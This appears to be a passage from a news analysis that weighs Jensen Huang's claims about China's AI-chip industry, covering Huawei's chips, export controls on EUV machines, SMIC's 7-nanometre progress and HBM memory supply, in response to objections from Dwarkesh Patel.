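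"Millions" could still be right if Huang was counting single dies or several years of production. But some of Huawei's past production is poor evidence for his argument. In 2025, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found TSMC dies and Samsung and SK Hynix memory in samples of the 910C. Huawei had either obtained these parts despite the export rules or stockpiled them earlier. Although sales of such chips show that Huawei had customers, they aren't evidence that Chinese suppliers had learned to make the parts.

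Huang told CSIS that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20% to 30%. He presumably meant AI chips, since China's chip industry as a whole has grown much more slowly. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. If China's output doubled every year and America's grew by 30%, China would catch up in a little over five years. But Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026, and if American output grew that fast, China would not catch up.

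Huang has better evidence on software. He told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for America if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei's chips first. DeepSeek's V4 already suits a Huawei chip as well as Blackwell. If other developers follow, Huawei will gain some of the advantage that Nvidia now gets from popular open models.

### What demand can't buy

Dwarkesh Patel's main objection was that Chinese factories can't get EUV machines, because export controls stop ASML from selling them there. He said they were stuck at 7 nanometres, while Nvidia would move on to 3, then 2, then 1.6.

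Chinese factories can print fine patterns with older DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment, so the factory makes fewer chips and throws more of them away. Huawei's customers can pay for more factories, but these would still need more equipment per working chip than TSMC does.

Huang answered that China has abundant electricity and can connect more of the older chips. He said Huawei is a networking company and had already shown that it could link many processors with optical connections. This is a good answer to the complaint that Chinese chips are inefficient. But it doesn't answer Patel's question about supply, because a country that needs twice as many chips for the same work has an even harder time making enough.

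Huang's claim that China wouldn't stay at 7 nanometres is better supported. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor with a denser version of its 7-nanometre process, though it was still well behind TSMC's 5-nanometre process. This is progress, but a phone processor is much smaller than an AI chip, and large chips are harder to make without defects.

Patel also overstated one part of his case when he said the most advanced HBM requires EUV. Micron has made both HBM3E and HBM4 from memory chips that it prints without EUV. Chinese companies still have trouble buying other equipment for making HBM, and memory could limit Huawei as much as processors do. Huawei said in 2025 that it would use HBM of its own design in its next chips, but it has not said how many it can make.

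China is a hard test of Huang's rule that suppliers need only "a demand signal". Huawei has the demand, and its suppliers also have government money. But ASML isn't allowed to sell those suppliers the machines they need most, so they can't persuade it to build more for them, as TSMC can. More demand will help China's factories grow, but probably not as fast as Huang expected Nvidia's suppliers to grow.

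If they do succeed, Nvidia's orders will not protect it. Reserving wafers at TSMC or memory at SK Hynix can delay AMD but not Huawei, which American rules already prevent from buying from either supplier. Huawei could then become a large competitor with a supply chain that Nvidia cannot influence.
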